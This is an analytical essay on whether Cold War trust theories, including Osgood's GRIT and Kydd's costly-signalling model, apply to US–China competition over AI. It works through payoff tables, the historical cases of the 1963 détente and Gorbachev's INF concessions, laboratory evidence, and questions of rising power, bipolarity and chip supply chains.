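# Do trust theories from the US–Soviet rivalry apply to US–China competition over AI?

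## What do trust theories built on the US–Soviet rivalry claim?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government worries about what the other will do with it. Both might be safer if both observed limits on it. But a government that holds back while its rival presses on could fall behind in a technology with military uses, and neither government can read the other's intentions directly. Political scientists have theories about how hostile states get out of this position. They based most of these theories on, or later tested them against, the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ran from the late 1940s to the Soviet collapse in 1991.

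The theories start from the security dilemma. A state that wants only to be safe buys arms. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the arms are for defence or attack, so it buys arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Robert Jervis gave the classic statement of the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), arguing that with no sovereign above them, even states content with the status quo find it hard to reach shared goals.

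Theorists usually simplify by assuming that a state is either security-seeking, meaning it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival, or greedy, meaning it prefers exploitation. Each government knows which kind its own state is but not which kind its rival is. Trust is its estimate of the probability that the rival is security-seeking. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it doesn't involve liking the other state. A trust of 0.3 means that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is security-seeking.

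Reassurance is action meant to raise that number. Statements alone do this badly, because a greedy state gains as much from professing peace as a security-seeking one does. Theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating. A standard example is scrapping the tanks that an invasion would need, which is a severe loss for a government planning to invade and a much smaller one for a government that is not.

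### Two games and a threshold

The two kinds of state correspond to two well-known games. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can slip away to catch a hare alone. Each does best if both stay, so the only reason to leave is doubt about the other. In the prisoners' dilemma each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, and reassurance has nothing to work on. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, put numbers on the two sets of preferences:

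| Outcome | Payoff to a security-seeking state | Payoff to a greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The types differ only in the top two rows. Both suffer equally from being exploited, and a good deal turns on that later.

Now take a security-seeking state whose trust in its rival is *t*. Suppose it expects a security-seeking rival to cooperate and a greedy one to defect. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 with probability 1 − *t*, or 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average. If it defects, it gets 1 from a cooperative rival and 0 from a greedy one, which averages *t*. Cooperation pays when

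2*t* − (1 − *t*) ≥ *t*, which simplifies to *t* ≥ 1/2.

The trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which a security-seeking state will risk cooperating, is therefore one half. At a trust of 1/3, cooperation is worth 0 on average and defection 1/3, so the state defects. At 2/3, cooperation is worth 1 and defection 2/3, so it cooperates. Two states that both want peace will arm against each other if each sees only a one-in-three chance that the other wants it too, even though neither has made a mistake. Different payoffs would change the threshold.

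The rival makes the same calculation, so even a security-seeking rival may defect out of fear. Suppose such a rival would cooperate only three times in four. The chance of meeting cooperation is then 0.75*t, which has to reach 1/2, so the trust required rises to 2/3. To cooperate, a government therefore has to believe both that the other side is security-seeking and that the other side believes the same of it.

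### Osgood's plan: an arms race in reverse

In October 1961, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, told Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, that the arms race itself offered hope of a way out. According to the student newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he reasoned that both powers had become geared to answering each other's moves. If threats drew threats, conciliatory moves might draw conciliation.

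The plan appeared in full in a book the next year under the name Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side begins without waiting for a negotiated deal. Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the government announces each step publicly before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of lowering tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It spreads the steps over different fields (science, trade, culture and law as well as weapons) and different parts of the world, so that the opponent cannot predict the next one. The steps must be sincere, since Osgood thought that allies and enemies alike would soon see through a pretence. The government continues for a considerable time even if the opponent does not respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. It takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.

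The plan depends on both of the last two rules, although they are in tension. Persistence is needed because a suspicious opponent will probably dismiss an isolated gesture as a trick. Graduation protects the initiator if the opponent accepts each concession and gives nothing back. Osgood evidently came to think the initiator needed more protection. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist, notes that Osgood's 1980 version had ten criteria and put much more weight on guarding the initiator against defection.

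The evidence usually cited for GRIT comes from a few months in 1963. In a speech at American University that June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a hotline. The Soviets also refrained from atmospheric tests while negotiators worked on a treaty banning them. By autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, blamed objections from allies (especially West Germany), the approaching election year, and a fear in Washington that public hopes were rising too high. The Soviets had begun to offer initiatives of their own, and Kennedy's government had to either respond to them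 or spoil the mood.

This is doubtful support for Osgood. Bidgood counts Kennedy, and later George H. W. Bush, as having used GRIT, and points to entries for Osgood's book in Kennedy's papers. One entry is for a copy that a member of the public mailed from Ann Arbor, which shows only that the book arrived. But the Clinton St. Quarterly also reported that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had given both leaders their own reasons to reduce tensions. The episode does show that bitter rivals can respond quickly to each other's unilateral steps. It shows much less about trust, because neither side gave up anything that would have closed off its later options.

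Bidgood reports that Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, has used this last point to criticize the plan as a whole. Each round of reciprocated gestures raises the stakes and the temptation to cheat. Nothing in GRIT ensures that a state that cooperated over a hotline will cooperate over missiles. A greedy state could reciprocate while the stakes are low and cheat once they are high.

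### Kydd's model: why the stakes must be neither trivial nor ruinous

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, stated that worry precisely and then answered it. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A state can send a believable signal even if it is afraid, as long as it is less reluctant than a greedy state would be in its place.

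The model has two rounds. The second uses the payoffs in the table above, and the first uses the same payoffs multiplied by a weight, α. At α = 0.2, the stakes in the first round are a fifth of those in the second, and at α = 2 they are twice as large. Both states choose at the same time in each round. After the first round, each state sees what the other did and revises its trust before choosing again.

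Suppose that in the first round security-seeking states cooperate and greedy states defect, so each state's move reveals its type. Two security-seekers then recognise each other and earn 2 each in the second round, while both states in any other pairing defect and earn 0. This pattern holds only if neither type would do better by acting differently.

A security-seeking state that cooperates in the first round gets 2α in that round and 2 in the second if its rival is also security-seeking, but loses α if the rival is greedy. If it defects, it may gain α, but its rival will then believe it is greedy, and it gets nothing more. A greedy state that defects in the first round takes 2α from a security-seeking rival and gets nothing afterwards. If it imitates a security-seeker instead, it gives up some of that gain and risks losing α to another greedy state, but it can exploit a trusting partner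 in the second round for 2. With trust at 1/3, below the one-round threshold, the expected totals are as follows.

| First-round stakes (α) | Security-seeker cooperates | Security-seeker defects | Greedy state imitates | Greedy state defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

In the top row both types prefer to cooperate, so the rival can't tell them apart by their cooperation. The greedy state accepts a small loss now for a large gain later. In the bottom row neither type will cooperate, because being exploited on an issue that big would do more harm than a good second round could make up for. The two types act differently only in the middle row. Only a security-seeker would make a cooperative first move there, so that move raises the rival's trust from 1/3 to certainty.

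For any level of trust below one half, the same algebra gives the range of stakes at which the types separate:

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

Greedy states imitate security-seekers if the stakes are below the lower bound, and security-seekers themselves find the risk too great if the stakes are above the upper bound. The range between the bounds runs from 2/3 to 2 at a trust of 1/3, from 0.5 to 1 at 1/4, and from 0.20 to 0.25 at 1/10. It never closes, because the upper bound is the lower bound, 2*t*, divided by a number smaller than one. The range exists because of the payoffs. Being exploited hurts both types equally, but only the greedy type also gives up a gain when it declines to exploit, so there must be some stakes that greedy states refuse and security-seekers accept.

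Outside that range, the model predicts worse outcomes. When trust is high and the opening stakes are low, everyone cooperates at first and greedy states strike in the second round, which is a simple version of Wheeler's objection to GRIT. When trust and stakes are both low, greedy states sometimes imitate security-seeking ones, so a cooperative move is only weak evidence that a state is security-seeking. Suppose two of six possible rivals are security-seeking and four are greedy, and half of the greedy ones imitate. Four of the six then cooperate, and two of those four are greedy, so cooperation raises trust from 1/3 to only 1/2, just enough to reach the threshold. Universal defection is also an equilibrium at any level of trust, because no state gains by being the only one to cooperate. Kydd sets that outcome aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, because states with enough trust to cooperate would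 be unlikely to settle on defection when both could do better. That seems reasonable for states with no shared past, but rivals with decades of hostility behind them might be stuck in mutual defection.

Kydd's opponents are the offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and so have to plan for the worst. They describe reassurance as a Goldilocks problem, in which every gesture is either safe enough for a greedy state to fake or too dangerous for a frightened state to make. Kydd replies that some gestures always avoid both problems, however low trust has fallen, and that deeper mistrust just calls for smaller opening stakes. This is logically right, given the payoffs, but it doesn't settle how much comfort a government should take from it. At a trust of 1/10, the first issue has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second,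 and no foreign ministry can weigh issues that finely. Nor does it know what number the other side has in mind for *t*.

Kydd's model fixes a problem in Osgood's plan, GRIT. Both theories start with small steps and build up to larger ones. Osgood worried mainly about steps that were too big, and in GRIT any sincere step helps. In Kydd's model, a step can also be too small, and a long series of tiny gestures may leave trust unchanged. The "cost" of the signal is a risk that a greedy state would not think worth taking. If the other state cooperates too, the state that sent the signal loses nothing and gets its share of the gains.

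### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet leadership in 1985. The centrepiece is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed on December 8, 1987. It abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles and, as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, recount, it lasted until 2019. Kydd treats the treaty as the first important costly signal of the period. Others followed, among them the cut of half a million troops that Gorbachev announced at the United Nations in December 1988, with no matching cut from the West. The argument is that a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have kept the missiles and the troops, since they were the means of doing it. Watching Gorbachev give them up, American officials had reason to conclude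 that they were dealing with a different type of state. (Gorbachev's reforms at home may have worked on them too.)

The events that led to the INF treaty fit the distinction between talk and signals fairly well. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) reconstructs them from memoirs and declassified records. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The proposal committed him to nothing unless the Americans accepted, and they turned it down. Some months later he ordered the Soviet negotiator at a conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections of military activity, over the resistance of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. The chief of the General Staff accused the negotiator of treason. The Soviets made three concessions in 1987. In February Gorbachev stopped making an INF deal conditional on limits to Reagan's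 planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which had prevented agreement at the Reykjavik summit the previous October. In June the Soviets accepted inspections of the sites where they made and stored the missiles. In July they offered to remove intermediate- and shorter-range missiles from Asia as well as Europe.

The American response fits Kydd's game less neatly. Both sides in the game move at the same time, but in 1986 and 1987 the Soviet side made nearly all the moves, and Reagan's government offered no equivalent concessions. Wheeler and colleagues think it also mattered that the Americans refrained from taking advantage. They cite Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who listed the restraints Reagan's government observed: it would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, would keep arms talks going despite other disputes, and would not gloat in public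 when the Soviets gave way. This looks closer to Osgood's strategy, in which the initiator persists even when the other side does not reciprocate, than to Kydd's game.

A harder objection is that Gorbachev had no choice. The Soviet economy was failing and the arms race was a burden on it, so perhaps any leader would have made the same concessions. That would seriously weaken Kydd's reading, because concessions reveal intentions only to the extent that a greedy state would have acted differently. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness made the new policy possible, and doubt that Gorbachev could have won support for it otherwise. But they argue that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, the closest contenders for the leadership in 1985, would most likely have continued the confrontation under the same pressures. Nobody can check this counterfactual, but it is plausible, and if it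 is true, the concessions did distinguish between types of leader.

Some scholars also argue that the concession was materially empty, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and was about as safe after giving up one class of missile as before. Wheeler and colleagues reply that which risks are tolerable depends on judgment and internal politics, and that Soviet generals plainly thought the risk was real. This disagreement may not matter much for Kydd's argument. With a wide margin of safety, a security-seeking state loses less if its rival takes advantage of a concession, so it can more easily make the first one. The concession still works as a signal if an expansionist state would have valued the weapons more than a security-seeking state did.

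### Accounts that begin with people

The theories described so far treat trust as a calculation. *Trust in International Relations* (Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma, 2018) covers this rationalist approach alongside constructivist and psychological ones. Two of these alternatives draw directly on the US–Soviet record. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), Deborah Larson argued that the superpowers missed chances to cooperate because their leaders interpreted each other's actions through fixed beliefs and discounted evidence that didn't fit. In Kydd's terms, the signals were sometimes good enough to justify more trust, but the leaders who received them didn't update their beliefs.

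In Wheeler's account, trust means accepting vulnerability in the expectation that the other person won't exploit it, and it grows between particular leaders who meet. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish believing that a counterpart means well from believing that the counterpart can deliver. By 1987 Gorbachev had come to believe that Reagan meant well but had reason to doubt that he could deliver, since the Republicans had lost the Senate and Reagan was caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal. On this account, Gorbachev could accept foreign inspectors in Soviet missile plants only because some trust already existed after the summits at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. American officials tended to assume instead that the inspections were a substitute for trust. Bernd Greiner goes further in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, arguing that the missiles would never have left Europe without the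 trust between the two men.

Kydd's and Wheeler's accounts could both be true, although they seem to put trust and concessions in opposite orders, because they are largely about different people. Kydd explains how Gorbachev's concessions led the Americans to trust him. Wheeler explains how trust made Gorbachev willing to risk the first concessions, a willingness that Kydd's model attributes to whatever level of trust a state starts with.

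The evidence for the interpersonal version is weaker than it looks because much of it comes from memoirs. In his, Gorbachev describes an April 1987 meeting in Moscow with the US secretary of state, George Shultz, as a milestone. But Wheeler and colleagues themselves report that Gorbachev accused the Americans at the meeting of something close to extortion, and told the Politburo at the time that Shultz had brought nothing new. He still made two more large concessions within three months. Either his underlying trust in Reagan survived the disappointment, as Wheeler and colleagues believe, or he had reasons to continue that did not depend on trust.

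### A laboratory test

The Cold War ended only once, and the theories were partly designed around that ending, so Yoder and Haynes sought other evidence by having people play Kydd's game for money. Their 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, produced 8,046 observations in 18 sessions at a Purdue University laboratory. A computer paired players at random and told each one whether their own payoffs were security-seeking or greedy, along with the chance (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that the other player was security-seeking. Players could earn up to a dollar in the second round, and the first-round stakes were set at one of six levels between 0.2 and 2 times those of the second. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated how sure they were.

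The experiment's design favoured the theory, because players knew the odds exactly and, in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and prior trust, fully rational pairs of security-seekers would always have cooperated in the second round. Yoder and Haynes had first tried the game with low prior trust only, but cooperation was so far below the prediction that they added two conditions with higher trust.

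The results largely moved in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. As the stakes rose, greedy players stopped cooperating sooner and more sharply than security-seeking ones. Security-seekers made fewer than 60 percent of cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Players also raised their trust more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as the model requires.

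However, reassurance often failed. Averaged over all levels of trust, second-round cooperation between two security-seekers peaked at just over 40 percent. Even with prior trust at 2/3, the best result was 54 percent. With prior trust at 1/3, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes, where reassurance should work best. Prior trust therefore mattered much more than Kydd's boldest statement allows. Yoder and Haynes note that the model itself implies a narrower workable range at low trust, so some drop in cooperation is expected.

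Part of the shortfall came from players who were more pessimistic than the evidence warranted. When cooperating in the first round was the rational choice, security-seekers still defected 43.4 percent of the time. They earned less as a result. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, players who cooperated in the first round earned 91 cents on average, while those who defected earned 65 cents. The defectors also learned less. After seeing the other player cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. Those people make cooperation harder for everyone else, because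 a player who expects some security-seekers to defect out of fear needs more trust before cooperating.

The experiment's subjects were undergraduates, and Yoder and Haynes allow that experienced policymakers might behave more as the model predicts. Policymakers might equally bring biases that a game between anonymous strangers doesn't provoke. The lowest prior trust the experiment tested was one in three. Rivals may well start below that level, where the model leaves only a narrow range of usable stakes and Yoder and Haynes have no data on how people behave.

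## Which features of the Cold War do these theories need?

Yoder and Haynes could impose the rules of Kydd's game on their subjects, but the game is a poor guide to what governments will do unless its rules already roughly describe their situation. Many features of the US–Soviet rivalry might explain why reassurance eventually worked, but the game's mechanism depends on only some of them.

| Feature of the US–Soviet case | Does the mechanism need it? | Condition in US–China competition over AI |
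|---|---|---|
| Two players, each acting as a unit | Yes | Two states lead, but private firms build most of the models |
| Moves the other side can see | Yes | Chips are physical objects; software is much harder to observe |
| Preferences that stay fixed between rounds | Yes | Uncertain, since a large gain in power might change a state's aims |
| A small first step | Yes | Available, though many small steps may be too cheap to mean anything |
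| Exploitation that the victim can survive | Yes | Likely for limited steps, doubtful if the rival gains a decisive lead |
| Economic separation | No | Absent |
| Ideological hostility | No | Present, but its importance is disputed |

(A decisive lead is an AI advantage large and lasting enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals.)

In Kydd's theory, a state infers another state's preferences from its acts. That inference may fail if an army or a company can act against its government's wishes. India and Pakistan are an example, and Wheeler has applied his interpersonal account of trust to their leaders. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, crossed the border by bus and signed a declaration at Lahore with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. That spring India discovered Pakistani troops on its side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil. Sharif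 later said that the army had kept the operation from him, which the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee may have been right to trust him but wrong to expect that Pakistan would act as Sharif wished.

Each side also has to see the other's first move before making its second, because a greedy state that can cheat unnoticed keeps both the gain and its reputation.

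These theories need states to have fixed preferences. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) treats a state's goals as ends it holds regardless of the constraints around it. A state's actions in the first round are informative only if it has the same goals in the second, and similar goals on different issues. Kydd suggests that the first round could be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty, but a state may be security-seeking about trade and greedy about territory. Yoder gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares a great deal about some of these and very little about others, so China has a reason to name the motive that worries Washington least. By the same logic, cooperation on preventing AI accidents would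 reveal little about a government's plans for military AI.

The last two requirements concern the size of the risk. First, the rivals need an issue they can divide, so that one piece can serve as the opening move. Nuclear arsenals suited this well because a government could give up one class of missile and keep the rest. Second, a state that loses the first round must still be able to protect itself in the next. In Kydd's game it can, because its defences are intact and it can defect. If a single loss could settle every later round, any step that risked it would be a large one.

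Unlike the five requirements, economic separation and ideological hostility are not rules of the game. Trade could still affect the result by changing the payoffs, and ideology could do so by lowering the trust that each side starts with, but the same model can be solved again with those new values. If one of the five requirements fails, the model itself has to change.

### Copying a policy and borrowing a mechanism

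A similar distinction helps clarify the wider debate over whether nuclear history holds lessons for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Some study the first attempts to control nuclear technology, and others study strategy between rival powers, international institutions or the safety regulation of power plants. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different for these lessons to help. Hatz replies that much of the work does not rely on close similarity. It borrows concepts from nuclear strategy, looks for mistakes to avoid, or uses old proposals to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

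The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. AI rules that would freeze one country's lead could meet the same objection. The plan also shows that a great power once discussed giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

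Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the critics' case in *AI and the A-bomb*. They list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and judge the differences more important. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, which puts a physical line between peaceful and military programmes. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Governments built only two of the notable machine-learning models of 2023, while firms built 51. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading.

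These are strong objections to copying a policy. If someone proposes nuclear-style inspections for AI, nearly every difference between uranium and software counts against the proposal. Borrowing a mechanism requires less similarity between the two cases, because only the differences that affect the mechanism's requirements matter. These include the leading role of private firms, which makes a state less like a single player, and the general-purpose nature of AI, which makes an act of restraint harder to interpret. Klyman and Piliero also list that AI has not yet caused mass deaths and that it can resemble human intelligence, but neither has much bearing on whether a greedy state would imitate a particular concession.

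Klyman and Piliero themselves borrow selectively from the Cold War. They recommend that governments notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs, on the model of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts how navies behave but not which ships they have. Several works in Hatz's review do the same. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, apply the logic of uranium controls to compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. They accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the leak of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

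Hatz defends the analogy persuasively, but mostly as an aid to thinking. A concept can help people describe a rivalry without predicting anything about it. But Kydd's theory predicts that certain cooperative moves will raise trust, so a government that relies on it needs evidence that his assumptions hold.

McNamara (2024) misses this point in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. The paper proposes applying GRIT to AI and suggests that the European Union might begin, because it trails the United States and China and puts less weight on military advantage. An EU initiative might well encourage talks, but it would not help Washington judge Beijing's intentions, because the EU would be taking the risk rather than China.

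Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, Dasdan compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions, including verification, barriers to entry and the overlap of economic and military value, and concludes that AI is the harder case. Some of the comparisons are hard to dispute, but the framework also assumes a prisoners' dilemma, in which every player is greedy. In practice, neither government knows whether its rival is greedy. Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Armies already at war have little reason to reassure each other, so the war is weak evidence about rivals at peace.

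### One success, by a declining power

Even if the assumptions held, the evidence for the theories would be thin. Hatz reports that nuclear history is limited as evidence, partly because it is a single case and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. Theories of trust have the further difficulty that, in their best-known success, the state that made the large concessions was losing ground to its rival, which may have made the concessions easier to believe.

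Yoder's argument about shifts in power explains why. A declining state has probably already shown what it wants, at the height of its power, and it becomes less dangerous with time, so its rival risks less by misjudging it. If American officials were wrong about Gorbachev, they could expect to face a weaker opponent later. A rising state, by contrast, has to behave well while it is weak, and a greedy one has a further reason to, because cooperation lets it keep growing without provoking opposition. Yoder thinks this is why American observers found China so hard to read in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but some observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way.

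Changing one payoff in Kydd's model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that one state is rising, and that if it is greedy, exploiting a trusting rival in the second round will be worth *G* to it, where the original payoff was 2. Trust on both sides is *t*. By imitating a security-seeker in the first round, the greedy state gives up α, the weight on the first-round payoffs, whatever its rival does: it gets α where it could have had 2α from a cooperative rival, and −α where it could have had 0 from a greedy one. In return it gets a chance *t* of taking *G* later. It will decline to imitate only if α is at least *tG*. The most that a security-seeker will risk has not changed, so the two types separate when

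*tG* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

With *G* at 2 this is the range from Kydd's original model, which never closes. With a larger *G* it can.

| Trust (*t*) | Usable stakes, power steady (*G* = 2) | Usable stakes, one state rising (*G* = 3) | Value of *G* above which no stakes work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 to 0.25 | None | 2.5 |

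Kydd's claim that a suitable gesture exists at any level of trust therefore depends on power staying fairly steady. At a trust of 1/10, no opening move can fully separate the types once the rising state's later prize grows by just over a quarter. Cooperation may still be somewhat informative beyond that point, because greedy states might cooperate only some of the time. Yoder and Haynes also note that in later formal models, reassurance is possible in principle even when power is shifting.

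In some of those models, the declining state can also act. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, argues that limited containment, applied whether or not the rising state behaves well, makes the rising state's cooperation more believable. In the terms used here, containment lowers *G*, because a greedy state gains less by pretending if it will meet some opposition anyway. If containment reduced *G* from 3 to 2.4, the usable range at a trust of 1/10 would reopen, but only between 0.24 and 0.25. This assumes that containment would not also make cooperation less attractive to a security-seeking rising state, though it probably would to some extent. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, likewise find that the ability to impose moderate losses short of war can help rivals give credible assurances.

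The other approach is to give a greedy state more to gain by acting early. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, shows that a declining state can withdraw from a region to tempt a hostile rising state to try to change the order there. If the rising state leaves the region alone, its restraint is stronger evidence that it isn't hostile than it was when a stronger power guarded the region. The drawback is that the declining state may lose the region.

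All of this assumes the observer knows roughly how the rising state weighs the present against the future. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, finds that reassurance is harder when the observer doesn't know this. A patient greedy state puts more weight on *G* than an impatient one, so an observer who can't judge the state's patience can't tell how large an opening concession has to be.

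At least one rising power has turned out to be compatible with the declining one. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open trading system, and the two had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere. British officials could not easily tell whether the United States was a free-rider or a future challenger. As American power grew, the disputes were settled largely in its favour, and the two countries mostly wanted the same things on the broader issues that remained. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, treats Britain's withdrawal from the hemisphere as retrenchment that drew out credible signals, and compares it with the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War, after which relations worsened. The comparison is useful because it includes a failure, but the British case was still a rather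 favourable one. Britain had a nearer rival in Germany, and it gave up little that it badly wanted to keep when it conceded local disputes to the Americans.

China has been the rising power overall, but it is less clear which country is rising in AI, where a breakthrough could suddenly make either one stronger. Each government may therefore have to ask whether the other is holding back only until it gets stronger. This was less of a concern in Washington when Gorbachev made concessions.

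The two governments may also be less unsure of each other's goals than the theories assume. Reassurance requires that uncertainty. Once two states know that their goals conflict, each has a reason to look more determined than it is, to win concessions. Yoder thinks US–China relations have moved in this direction as China's rise has slowed. Beijing used to play down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, and now advertises its willingness to fight for them. Two states can bargain over one issue while reassuring each other about another, and Yoder thinks the United States is still uncertain about, among other things, China's intentions towards the international economic order. AI is hard to assign to either kind of issue, because a government that wants to look ready to fight over Taiwan will be reluctant to give up military AI that it might need there.

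## Does it matter whether the rivalry is bipolar and ideological?

Kydd's model has two players, and the nuclear arms race had roughly two. Political scientists call a world with two superpowers bipolar, one with a single superpower unipolar, and one with three or more great powers multipolar. They disagree about which kind of world the United States and China now compete in.

Øystein Tunsjø, a Norwegian scholar who wrote *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics*, told Kuo (2019) in an interview that the structure is much the same as in the Cold War, with two states far stronger than all the others and no third power able to challenge them. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reached the same conclusion from statistics. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) took the countries that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, worked out which statistics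 would have identified them, and applied those statistics to the present. Most great powers were much weaker than the leading state of their time. *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind, 2025) puts the median at 27 percent of the leader's GDP. China is well above that, and on most measures above the Soviet Union too.

| Share of the US level | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 44% | 130% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 16% | 36% |
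| Military spending | 100% | 32% |

China's GDP figure is evidently adjusted for lower Chinese prices, since at market exchange rates its economy is smaller than America's. China trails the Soviet Union only in military spending. Lind notes that China spends about 2 percent of its GDP on defence, while the Soviets spent up to 14 percent.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think this is the wrong way to measure power. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they describe the world as partially unipolar. They distrust China's GDP statistics and argue that a large economy no longer converts quickly into military strength because modern weapons are so hard to make. They list 13 kinds of equipment that a military needs to operate worldwide, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport planes. In eight of them, China had less than a fifth of the American total. American firms also took 53 percent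 of profits in high-technology industries, against 6 percent for Chinese firms. A reply, *The End of the American Era*, accepted that the United States was still the strongest country but argued that these same indicators are evidence against unipolarity.

Some of the case for unipolarity is out of date. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*, published in winter 2015–16, Brooks and Wohlforth gave China's much lower level of technology as one reason it was nowhere near being a peer of the United States. "Much lower" no longer describes China's level in AI well, and Lind counts AI among the fields where China has succeeded.

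Most of this dispute, though, doesn't matter for a theory of trust. Both camps rank the United States and China first and second, far ahead of everyone else. They disagree about the gap between the two, but Kydd's model does not require equal players. Tunsjø's views on geography may matter more. In Cold War Europe, the Soviet army was stronger on land and the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter it, so any clash risked becoming a nuclear war. In East Asia, water and the US Navy protect America's main allies. Tunsjø thinks leaders there might risk a limited war at sea, believing it would not escalate. If so, a greedy state has more to gain from exploiting a trusting rival, which raises *G* in the model of a rising state and calls for a larger first concession.

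### Suppliers and allies

Other countries are a bigger problem for the two-player model, because they can affect what Washington and Beijing are able to offer each other. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of the fast memory these chips need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas every dual-use item on the nuclear exporters' control list has at least six manufacturers.

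Belfield sees this concentration as an opportunity. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with internationally certified rules on frontier AI could import the most advanced chips, and a handful of suppliers could enforce that. But any one of those suppliers could also wreck the agreement. Taiwan is an especially awkward participant, since Beijing claims the island and would be very unlikely to sign an agreement with its government.

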